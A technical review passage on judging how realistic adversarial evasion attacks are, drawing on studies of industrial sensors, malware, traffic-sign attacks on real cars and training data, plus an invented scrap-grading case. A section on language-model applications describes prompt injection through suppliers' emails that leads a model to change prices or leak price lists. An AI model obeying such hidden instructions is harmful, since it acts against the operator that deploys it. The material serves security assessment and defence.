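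The score is too weakly supported to use in an assessment. Ennaji and colleagues claim that it correlates closely with success rates, but they report only one configuration, which cannot establish a correlation or determine three weights. They also describe a target with six features and a surrogate with four of the same features, which by their own formula makes f about 0.67. The score compares two models, so an attack could be rated realistic even if its inputs cannot occur. The rules for recalculating fields are more useful to an assessor than the score.

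### Sensor readings

Readings in an industrial plant depend on one another and on their own recent past. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around these dependencies and attacked 14 detectors that look for sabotage in plant data. The data came from SWaT, a real water-treatment testbed, and BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network. The attacker can alter readings on their way from the sensors to the controllers and see whether the detector raises an alarm, but cannot tamper with the pumps and valves.

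Altered readings must stay within each sensor's valid range, and the alteration may change only gradually from one moment to the next. Many detectors examine overlapping stretches of time, so a reading that falls in two stretches must be altered the same way in both. The benchmark's own attack, CorrShift, shifts one sensor by 1% of the range of its readings, moving positively correlated sensors in the same direction and negatively correlated ones in the opposite direction. It tries this with each sensor and keeps the version that causes the most errors.

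These constraints did little to protect the detectors. Accuracy fell to zero for both a random forest, from 98.5%, and a convolutional neural network, from 99.7%. At zero accuracy, a detector misses every real attack and raises a false alarm on every normal reading. A network that smoothed its input first was still 67.4% accurate.

Ghosh and colleagues also credit a support vector machine, another type of classifier, with some robustness because it kept an accuracy of 12.1%. Its precision was 12.1% too, and its recall was 100%. Attacks make up about 12% of the SWaT data, so a detector that labelled every reading an attack would get the same scores, and operators would soon ignore it.

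The benchmark learns the correlations from data and has no physical model of the plant. When more water flows into a tank, its level should rise steadily, but CorrShift adds a fixed amount to both the flow and level readings for a whole batch. A simple rule comparing flow with level might catch some samples that the benchmark counts as valid, although a 1% shift could be too small to detect.

### Whether training on impossible inputs protects a model

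Realistic attacks are slow to run, so a company may prefer to train its model on unrealistic ones and hope that the protection extends to real attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this by training models on unrealistic examples and then attacking them with realistic ones, in three use cases with seven datasets. The realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms, altered the traffic of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) within the rules of the domain, and modified actual malware files.

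The difference in running time was largest for malware, where the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds per example, against 0.002 seconds for a standard gradient attack. At those speeds, generating 10,000 training examples would take more than five days with the realistic attack and about 20 seconds with the gradient attack.

The unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, worked well for botnet detection, helped only to a limited extent for text, and failed to protect the malware model. Generating more of them did not close the gap. To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved an example and how far they moved it, relative to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wanted. In the botnet and text cases, the unrealistic attacks moved examples in similar directions to the realistic ones and about as far. In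 the malware case, they moved examples in other directions and a much shorter distance.

A vendor's assurance that a model has had adversarial training is therefore incomplete unless the vendor also names the attack used in training and gives some evidence that it resembles a realistic attack on the deployment. If the steelworks trained its model on images with altered pixels, it could not assume that the model would withstand an attack that rearranges the metal.

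### Constraints that are too strict

If a rule wrongly excludes an input, it also excludes the attacks that would use that input, making the deployment look safer than it is. In work on Android malware, for example, one attack added features to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app uses. Preprocessing could undo this by detecting permissions that the app never used, so a defender might have wrongly concluded that added features posed no threat.

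Pierazzi and colleagues copied working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, so the added features came with code that used them. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes on average to produce each app. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, which few outsiders do, but a test that allowed changes only to an app's manifest would have excluded the attack.

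McCarthy and colleagues warn against overconfidence about what attackers know, and assumptions about what attackers can change deserve the same suspicion. For example, FEVA-ICS assumes that an attacker cannot change the pumps and valves, but this holds only until the attacker takes over a controller.

It helps an assessor to separate impossible inputs from unusual ones. For example, if an insurer's software calculates BMI from height and weight, a record whose BMI contradicts them is impossible, while an applicant who is 2.10 m tall is only unusual. Anomaly detection cannot tell the two apart, because it measures how far a record departs from past data. Unusual inputs should stay in the test, perhaps with a note that somebody might notice them.

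It also helps to run each rule over genuine records. The applicant's exact BMI is 29.388, but the record shows 29.4, so a rule that required the two to match exactly would reject an honest applicant. A rule that rejects genuine records is too strict, unless the records contain mistakes. If a rule accepts them all, that is weaker evidence in its favour, because past records may contain nothing like what a determined attacker would try.

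### Which changes to a load of scrap survive

The supplier at the hypothetical steelworks can choose and arrange the metal, but the load must be cheap enough that the supplier profits from a better grade. It must also look like ordinary scrap to anyone at the gate. Finally, the effect must persist after software crops, shrinks and compresses the photograph, since this processing tends to remove fine detail.

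Physical conditions matter too, because the supplier prepares the load in one place and the camera photographs it in another. Someone who knows the yard could record a first judgement for each kind of change. The entries below are invented.

| Change to the load | Tipping before the photograph | Dust | Different light | Different camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of each piece | Destroyed | Mostly survives | Weakened by shadows | Weakened |
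| Good metal on top | Mostly destroyed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Unusual colour or shine on some pieces | Partly survives | Weakened | Weakened | Partly survives |
| Different mix of shapes throughout the load | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A published pixel pattern is the most fragile manipulation because it depends on exact positions. The steelworks currently photographs loads before tipping them off the truck, so tipping offers no protection yet, although the drive may shift some pieces. A different mix of shapes is the hardest change to rule out because it needs no precision. It would work if the model had learned to associate certain shapes with a better grade.

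A change can be worth making even if it works only some of the time. If preparing a load costs 50 euros and a better grade brings in 1,000, the supplier breaks even when 5% of prepared loads get the better grade on the invoice, provided that a failed attempt costs nothing extra. An arrangement that worked on three loads in ten, say when the light was right and the metal clean, would still net an average of 250 euros a load. To rule out a change on physical grounds, the assessor needs reason to believe that it would work on fewer than 5% of loads under the conditions at the gate. Engineers can get a first impression by arranging one load and photographing it at different hours, from slightly different positions, and again after a dusty day.

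## Following the attack through the whole system

A supplier who finds an arrangement of scrap that fools the model profits only if the wrong grade reaches the invoice. In an industrial system, several stages may prevent that. Software prepares the input, other sensors or earlier readings may contradict it, thresholds and business rules determine what happens to the output, and a person may check the result. An assessor can list these stages in order and estimate how often the attack gets through each one.

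### Multiplying success rates

As with the assessor's first three checks, the chance that an attack gets through every stage is the product of the stages' success rates, where each rate counts only the attempts that got through the earlier stages.

Suppose the invented steelworks adds two checks. Software compares the weight of each load with its grade, and crane operators report loads that look worse than their grade. Of every 100 loads a supplier prepares, the model overrates 80. The weight check accepts 40 of those, and the operators let 12 of the 40 through. The attack's end-to-end success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12.

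A rate of 12% is much lower than 80% but still well above the 5% at which a 50-euro preparation covers its cost. The supplier would make an average profit of 70 euros a load, or 64 euros after allowing for the inspectors.

Multiplying the rates can give the wrong answer if someone measured each one separately. Say the steelworks has two cameras, and the supplier's arrangement fools each of them on 50% of loads. Multiplying gives 25%, but perhaps the arrangement relies on sunlight glinting off the metal, so it fools each camera 90% of the time on sunny days and 10% of the time on overcast ones. If half the days are sunny, it fools both cameras on 81% of loads on sunny days and 1% on overcast days, or 41% overall. The second camera adds little protection because it tends to fail when the first one does.

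If 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 had been separate rates instead of conditional ones, the combined rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The best way to narrow the range is to send the same manipulated inputs through all the stages and record where each one stops. A check's record on ordinary errors is a poor substitute for this test. Crane operators might notice most honest grading mistakes but miss a load that the supplier topped with good metal so it would look good from above.

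### Stop signs in simulated driving

Research on traffic signs shows how much the later stages can matter. Many cars recognise signs using a camera and an object detector, a model that locates and names things in an image. In a hiding attack, someone puts a printed pattern on a real sign so that the detector misses it. Most researchers test only the detector. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of 63 works on attacks and defences, found that only 16 evaluated the effect on how the vehicle drives.

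Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, looked at what happens after the detector misses a stop sign. They printed signs with the patterns of three published attacks, filmed them from a driving lane from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each of four detectors recognised the sign in each stretch of road. They reproduced those rates in a driving simulator by randomly deleting detections. The simulated car also had a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, and software that planned its route and controlled its speed.

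Across five combinations of attack and detector, these white-box attacks hid the sign about 45% of the time on average, and the most effective one did so 71% of the time. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The attacks failed because they did not work well enough while the car still had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors still recognised the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to brake.

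An attacker who knows this can design a better pattern. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the stretch between where the detector can first detect the sign and where the car must brake. They also changed the mix of sign sizes for which they optimised the pattern. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common, but a sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the sign appears at each size with a frequency proportional to 1/s². With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs in situations where it had previously always stopped, which showed that the rest of the system had been a good defence only against attackers who did not take it into account.

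The original attacks sometimes succeeded without being redesigned. At 35 miles per hour, one of them caused no violations when the car could brake at 6.0 metres per second squared. When braking was limited to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, also used without redesign, caused collisions in about 47% of runs.

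Deleting detections at random may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. With the settings of the Baidu Apollo self-driving system, the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance of missing any particular six in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. On a real road, glare or a bad angle can last for many frames, so misses tend to cluster and long gaps are more likely.

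### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Simulations use detectors that researchers can download, and a manufacturer's detector may behave differently. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system, but success against one system is weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025.

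The researchers chose the three hiding attacks that had already shown transferability in physical tests. The tests on the cars were black-box, so they crafted each pattern on two surrogate models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made five targets and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and target. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

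| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar academic models | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both succeeded against stop-sign recognition in the same car, on all three drives. The academic results were a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had looked the most dangerous but never worked, and one car was reliably fooled by RP₂, which had looked the weakest.

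Three drives is a small sample for any one combination, since an attack that works on 63% of drives would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from four of those brands. They also drove only in sunny weather and could not determine why one car was so much easier to fool.

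### How remembering a sign changes the odds

The success rate may be low partly because some cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. Ordinary object trackers typically discard a hidden object within about three seconds.

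Memory makes a hiding attack harder, because the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. It helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because the car only has to make the mistake once. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each one independently with probability x, then

P(hiding) = xᵐ and P(fake sign) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the fake sign 96.9% of the time. A paper that averaged over frames would report 50% for both.

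To apply this to measured data, Wang and colleagues divide the detection distance d into n stretches with hiding success rates f₁ to fₙ. If the car travels at speed v and needs to see a sign for a time t to remember it, there are d/(vt) moments, and

P(hiding) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt)).

They used this formula to recalculate the results of the three attacks against the detectors for which their designers had built them.

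| Attack | Average over distances | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against six unfamiliar academic models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the rate on the real cars. The formula can also change which of two attacks looks better. Against the detector SIB was designed for, its hiding attack worked about three times as often per frame as its fake stop sign, but with memory the fake sign succeeded 87.6% of the time. One refinement for fake signs raised the average over distances by 22 percentage points, but raised the rate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

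The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. The tests showed only that t is at most one second, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames over 30 metres while the car travels at 25 miles per hour, the formula gives a success rate of about 75% if t is one second and 0.4% if t is 0.05 seconds.

The formula also assumes that the moments are independent, although the light and the printed pattern stay the same throughout an approach. If the attack tends to succeed at all of them or none, the formula underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates fake signs. The car tests are consistent with this, since every combination worked on either all three drives or none.

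Memory cannot fully explain the failures on the cars either, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks that the researchers tried on it, while the car they fooled had memory. The tests may also have made hiding look harder than it is on the road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, taking about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in less than three seconds, so the attack has fewer chances to fail.

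### Fake signs on commercial cars

A later study fits the prediction that fake signs are an easier attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like advertisements or street art but are detected as traffic signs. They developed the posters against public models, then drove two commercial cars past them ten times in each scenario. A 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs.

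The difference from the 6.67% for hiding attacks could be due to memory, but the posters were also a stronger attack than earlier ones. In a simulation with digital images and eight detectors, they worked 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB.

A fake sign appearing on the dashboard does not show that the attack affects driving. The researchers watched the dashboard but did not test whether the cars would brake, and a driver on a motorway would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit. They tested braking only in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier fake signs, including SIB's, never made it stop, because the detector recognised them only at short range, when the car had too little time to react. So even a fake sign that a car would register and remember can be recognised too late to affect its driving.

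### Rules, thresholds and people

The same reasoning applies wherever a system combines several readings. Suppose the invented steelworks takes five photographs of each load, and a supplier's arrangement fools the model on 30% of photographs. The supplier's chance of success depends on the rule for combining the five grades into one.

| Rule | Photographs fail independently | Photographs always fail together |
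|---|---|---|
| Use the best grade | 83% | 30% |
| Use the majority grade | 16% | 30% |
| Use the worst grade | 0.2% | 30% |

Photographs taken a second apart from the same position would probably give results closer to those in the right-hand column, so the choice of rule would matter little. Taking them from different sides, or before and after tipping, would make them more independent. Using the worst grade is the safest rule against suppliers who cheat, but it would underpay honest ones.

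Disagreement between readings can be a warning of an attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that physical adversarial examples are unstable on video, with the model's prediction close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. If the attack succeeded or failed independently on each of the five photographs, and the steelworks sent every load with conflicting grades to an inspector, the inspector would see about 83% of the manipulated loads. This rule would be practical only if unmanipulated loads rarely received conflicting grades.

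Thresholds can either stop an attack or let it avoid scrutiny. If the model estimates that a load is 71% clean steel and the higher price starts at 75%, an attack that raises the estimate to 74% does not raise the price. A researcher who counted any increase as a success would overstate the danger. But if inspectors see only the loads the model is unsure about, they can miss an attack that produces a wrong estimate with high confidence, as could the experts who reviewed uncertain phishing pages.

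Human review needs its own conditional rate, because an inspector who sees the model's grade before looking at the load may be inclined to agree with it, making the two checks fail together. Recording the inspector's grade before showing the model's would keep the checks more independent. Timing also matters. If the steelworks melts the scrap before anyone questions the invoice, there may be nothing left to inspect.

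### Weaknesses outside the model

So far the surrounding system has mostly made attacks harder, but it can also add weaknesses of its own. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that a team with full access to deployed products used by millions of people found many vulnerabilities in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

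In one kind of failure, a model that should have rejected invalid inputs let them through, and later models had to process data unlike any they were built for. The later models' behaviour was then undefined and could reveal information that helped an attacker. The team also found that methods for rejecting invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected. A chain of models can therefore be easier to attack than its last model alone.

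Updating such a chain is slow because the code after a model depends on its outputs following a familiar pattern. Some systems had to keep an old version of a model running until the new one had processed enough data. A known weakness could therefore remain exploitable for a long time. The team recommends putting separate defences in front of the model, since engineers can change these defences quickly without retraining it.

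The paper also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the model thoroughly. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can therefore block some attacks before they succeed. These lessons come from one company's experience, and the paper gives no figures for how often each problem occurred.

A test of the model alone would miss a weakness in image scaling. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 400 by 300 by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction. Only 1% of the original pixels reach the model. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls the entire small image, while the large one looks almost normal to a person. Testers who feed small images directly to the model never run the vulnerable scaling step. Averaging each block of 100 pixels instead would largely remove the weakness.

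An attacker may also exploit an ordinary security flaw in a library that the system shares with other software. If the library that opens image files has such a flaw, a malformed file could crash the grader or run the attacker's code. Making the model more robust does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to fool the model.

A scrap supplier who has no access to the image file could do little with either weakness, but both would matter if the steelworks let suppliers upload photographs for grading. An assessor should therefore trace the input from where it enters the system, as well as the output from where it leaves the model.

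### Applications built on language models

The surrounding system matters just as much for applications built on language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow them, because it receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. The consequences depend on which tools the application gives the model and what the model can do with them without human approval.

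Suppose the invented steelworks uses a language model to read suppliers' emails, and 40% of the time the model follows a hidden instruction to raise a price. The attack's end-to-end success rate could differ greatly between three applications that use the same model.

| Application | Model obeys | Price changes, if the model obeys | Price changes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises emails and cannot change prices | 40% | 0% | 0% |
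| Proposes changes for a clerk to approve | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Changes prices directly | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The 0% applies only to this goal, and a false summary could still mislead a clerk. The 4% success rate is riskier than it looks because an attacker can easily send many emails. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 emails would succeed 87% of the time, although the clerk would probably become suspicious long before then. An application that can read outside emails, open confidential price lists and send messages also gives an attacker a way to obtain the lists. Removing any one of those abilities closes that route, even if the model readily follows the attacker's instructions.

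Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, propose a similar analysis for AI agents, which plan and act with some independence. They divide an agent into layers for perception, reasoning and action, and argue that a fault can pass from one layer to the next and that no single defence covers all three. The framework can help engineers decide where to look for weaknesses, but the researchers tested only standard attacks on image classifiers, so they provide no success rates for attacks on agents.

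Radanliev and colleagues also searched a large publication database and found 101 records on adversarial attacks on agentic AI, compared with 973 on attacks on AI in general. A company that uses an agent will therefore often have to measure the rates itself, giving the agent the same tools and permissions it has in daily use.

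## How training and inference data decide whether evasion works

An attack that worked in a study may not work on the deployed model, even if a wrong output would get through every stage of the system, because the deployed model learned from different data and receives different inputs. Two models with the same architecture and accuracy can differ greatly in how easily small input changes cause errors, so an assessor has to compare the data as well as the models.

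### Two datasets with the same accuracy

A small mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose good and poor loads of scrap are equally common, and d features describe each load. Every feature averages +m for good loads and −m for poor ones, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier adds up the features and labels the load good if the sum is positive.

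For a good load, the sum has mean dm and standard deviation √d. The classifier is right when the sum is above zero, which has probability

Φ(dm/√d) = Φ(√d·m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By symmetry, the accuracy on poor loads is the same. Now let an attacker shift each feature by at most e. The best attack shifts all of them by e towards the wrong class, so the accuracy becomes Φ(√d·(m − e)).

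| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weak features, m = 0.2 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 4 strong features, m = 1 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish these two cases. A better classifier would not help with the weak features either, because the attacker could shift each of them by only 0.2 and give good and poor loads exactly the same distribution. Any classifier would then be right at most half the time.

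Real data usually contain both kinds of feature. If a dataset had all 104 features, the most accurate classifier would weight each one by its m. It would be right 99.8% of the time without an attack but only 61.1% with one. A classifier that ignored the weak features would be right 97.7% of the time without an attack and 91.9% with one. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the more vulnerable classifier.

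### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image models make this trade. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each x. A useful feature that is not robust is fragile (they call it "non-robust"). In the small model, the averages before and after the change are 0.2 and −0.1 for a weak feature, and 1 and 0.7 for a strong one.

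To test whether fragile features cause vulnerability, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and kept the training method the same. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and started with a robust model, meaning one that already resisted attacks. For each training picture, they took another picture at random, altered it until the robust model represented it internally in almost the same way as the original, and gave it the original's label. The new training set therefore contained mainly the features that the robust model used. They built a control set the same way, using an ordinary model in place of the robust one, then trained new models on both sets and tested them on the original test pictures.

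| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack (L₂ change up to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Built from the ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Built from the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% |

The models in the last two rows are almost equally accurate, yet one withstands the attack on about half the test pictures and the other on hardly any. A company could not collect such a training set directly, because making it required a robust model, but the comparison isolates the effect of the data.

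A second experiment showed that fragile features carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class, so every picture looked mislabelled to a person. A new model trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 44% on a newer test set with somewhat different pictures, so a modest change in the data does not necessarily remove the weakness that an attack exploits.

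Whether a feature is fragile depends on what the attacker can change. For example, faint noise in a photograph of a load of scrap barely affects the mix of shapes it shows, but a supplier can change that mix by rearranging the metal.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features may not explain all of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap. If that is right, two models trained on similar data could still differ in vulnerability because they store features differently. The finding that changing only the training data can make a model far more robust would still hold.

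### Changing the data but not their meaning

Robustness can also change when the pictures still show the same things. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made several versions of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They smoothed the digits or pushed the pictures' pixel values towards their extremes, keeping the contents recognisable. On each version they trained one model normally and another by adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs as training examples. They then ran a white-box attack on the adversarially trained model, using test images from the same version.

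| Version of the data | Ordinary model, no attack | Adversarially trained model, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Original digits | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Heavily smoothed digits | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| Original pictures | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| Heavily saturated pictures | 92.9% | 79.4% |

The attacker could change each pixel by 0.3 of the full range for digits but by about 0.03 for pictures, so the two groups are not comparable. Within each group, ordinary accuracy varies by at most about two percentage points, while accuracy under attack varies by 15 points for the digits and 36 for the pictures.

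Making a task harder can even make a model more resistant to attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced pictures of clothing to outlines, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. When they brightened and darkened the CIFAR-10 pictures to imitate different lighting and camera settings, ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same, but accuracy under attack again varied widely.

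Ding and colleagues retrained the model for every version, so their results are relevant to plants that each train a model on their own photographs. Two such plants could have equally accurate models that differ in vulnerability because their cameras have different settings. Ding and colleagues did not test what happens when the camera changes but the model stays the same.

Properties of the steelworks' photographs can suggest why their vulnerability might differ from another dataset's, but measuring them cannot replace a test. Ding and colleagues found that the distance between classes correlated with robustness, but when they rescaled three versions of the digits to have the same distance, accuracy under attack still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on eight properties of data, including dimensionality, density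 and label quality. They found that most papers examine one property at a time, although changing one usually changes others, and that most experiments use only images.

### How much training data robustness needs

In the small model, the classifier already had the right weights. A real classifier estimates its weights from examples, so they contain errors. The errors for different features largely cancel out on ordinary inputs but add up under attack, because an attacker who shifts every feature by e can lower a linear classifier's score by e times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

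Suppose there are 10,000 features with m = 0.2, and the attacker can shift each by 0.06. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, after reversing the signs of the poor loads. Trained on a single example, it is right on more than 99.9% of unaltered loads but only about 20% of attacked ones. With four examples, it is right on more than 99% of both.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their version of the model, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes a number of examples roughly proportional to e²√d, and no learning algorithm can do much better. Multiplying the number of features by a hundred therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten. The requirement disappears if each feature can only be +1 or −1, because rounding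 the features removes any small change. The formula contains unknown constants, so the steelworks cannot use it to determine whether 8,000 loads are enough.

Experimental results matched the theory. On more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving long before accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on essentially all of its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures. A company that measured robustness on loads from its own training set could therefore badly overestimate it.

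Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into wrong answers on unaltered inputs and answers that change when the input changes slightly. Reducing the second part requires no labels, and doing so improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The steelworks could use photographs of loads that no inspector had graded, if it knew which changes to a load don't affect the correct grade.

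More training data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that a larger training set can reduce a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Moving the boundary and moving the inputs

Training data shape the boundary between classes, and inference data determine how many real inputs lie close enough to it for an attacker to push them across. A change in either can make an attack easier, as the dataset with four strong features shows.

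If 90% of the training loads are good, the most accurate classifier classifies a load as good whenever the sum of its features exceeds −1.10 (−ln 9 / 2m) instead of 0, so the boundary moves towards the poor loads. If the training data are balanced but the steelworks installs a brighter camera that adds 0.3 to every feature, the loads move while the boundary stays in place.

| Situation | All loads, no attack | Poor loads, no attack | Poor loads, under attack |
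|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data, original camera | 97.7% | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| 90% of loads good, original camera | 98.8% | 92.7% | 80.2% |
| Balanced training data, brighter camera | 95.7% | 91.9% | 78.8% |

The entries are the percentages of loads that the classifier grades correctly. In the original situation, 8.1% of attacked poor loads pass as good. The unbalanced training data raise this to 19.8%, and the brighter camera raises it to 21.2%. Overall accuracy hardly reflects these increases, and in the unbalanced case it even goes up, so an assessor should calculate the attack's success rate separately for the class that the attacker starts from. The direction of a change also matters, since a darker camera that subtracted 0.3 would make the supplier's task harder.

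Rare classes can also be vulnerable because the model has seen too few examples of them. However, Xiong and colleagues describe a study in which a class's density, meaning how closely its examples resemble each other, predicted its robustness better than the number of examples did. If poor loads vary more than good ones, the steelworks may need more examples of the poor ones. Other studies in their review found that adversarial examples are common in sparsely covered regions of the data, so a supplier who brings an unusual kind of scrap may have an advantage before changing anything.

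Label errors can also make evasion easier. A model that memorises mislabelled examples learns a more complicated boundary, and parts of it run close to correctly labelled inputs. Xiong and colleagues cite a proof that a classifier which fits random label errors in a large training set is likely to be vulnerable to evasion, even if nobody planted the errors.

Distribution shift can also happen gradually, which is called drift. For example, dust builds up on the lens, or suppliers start to bring more scrap from electric cars. Quarterly retraining adjusts the decision boundary to the new loads and may restore the old accuracy. But the results of Ding and colleagues suggest that robustness could still differ from before, so a robustness test from before the change may be out of date.

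### Whether all high-dimensional models are vulnerable

Several theorems seem to imply that every model with thousands of inputs is vulnerable whatever its data, which would make comparing datasets pointless. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. If a region contains at least half of the probability, almost all the remaining points lie very close to it.

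Ding and colleagues give an example with ten equally common classes and inputs spread evenly over all possible images. An L₂ change of 0.5 would be enough to fool even a perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of inputs. If the attacker spreads that change evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, each colour value shifts by about two of the 255 brightness levels.

Real photographs do not satisfy the assumption that images are drawn evenly from all possible ones, since almost every image drawn that way looks like random noise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes more general results, but each still assumes something about the data or the classifier. One assumes that the probability density of each class stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows. Others assume that the data show concentration of measure and that the classifier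 already makes some errors. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) adds that such results hold in the limit of very many dimensions, while natural images may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

As a counterexample, Ding and colleagues trained a model on the black-and-white digits with 97.65% accuracy and a mathematical guarantee that changing every pixel by up to 0.3 could not raise its error on the test set above 3.00%. For the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small part of the input space. Real images may well meet this condition, but that does not ensure that training will find a robust classifier. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect on actual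 datasets and concluded that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

In the small model, the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to robustness. If ordinary accuracy is held at 97.7% as d grows, m must shrink to 2/√d, and accuracy under attack, Φ(2 − √d·e), falls towards zero. But if m stays fixed at a value above e, accuracy under attack is Φ(√d·(m − e)), which rises towards 100%. Extra features therefore reduce robustness when they spread the same evidence more thinly and increase it when each adds evidence of its own. Xiong and colleagues report a similar result for real images: digits enlarged to the dimensions of CIFAR-10 still produced more robust models than the CIFAR-10 pictures did.

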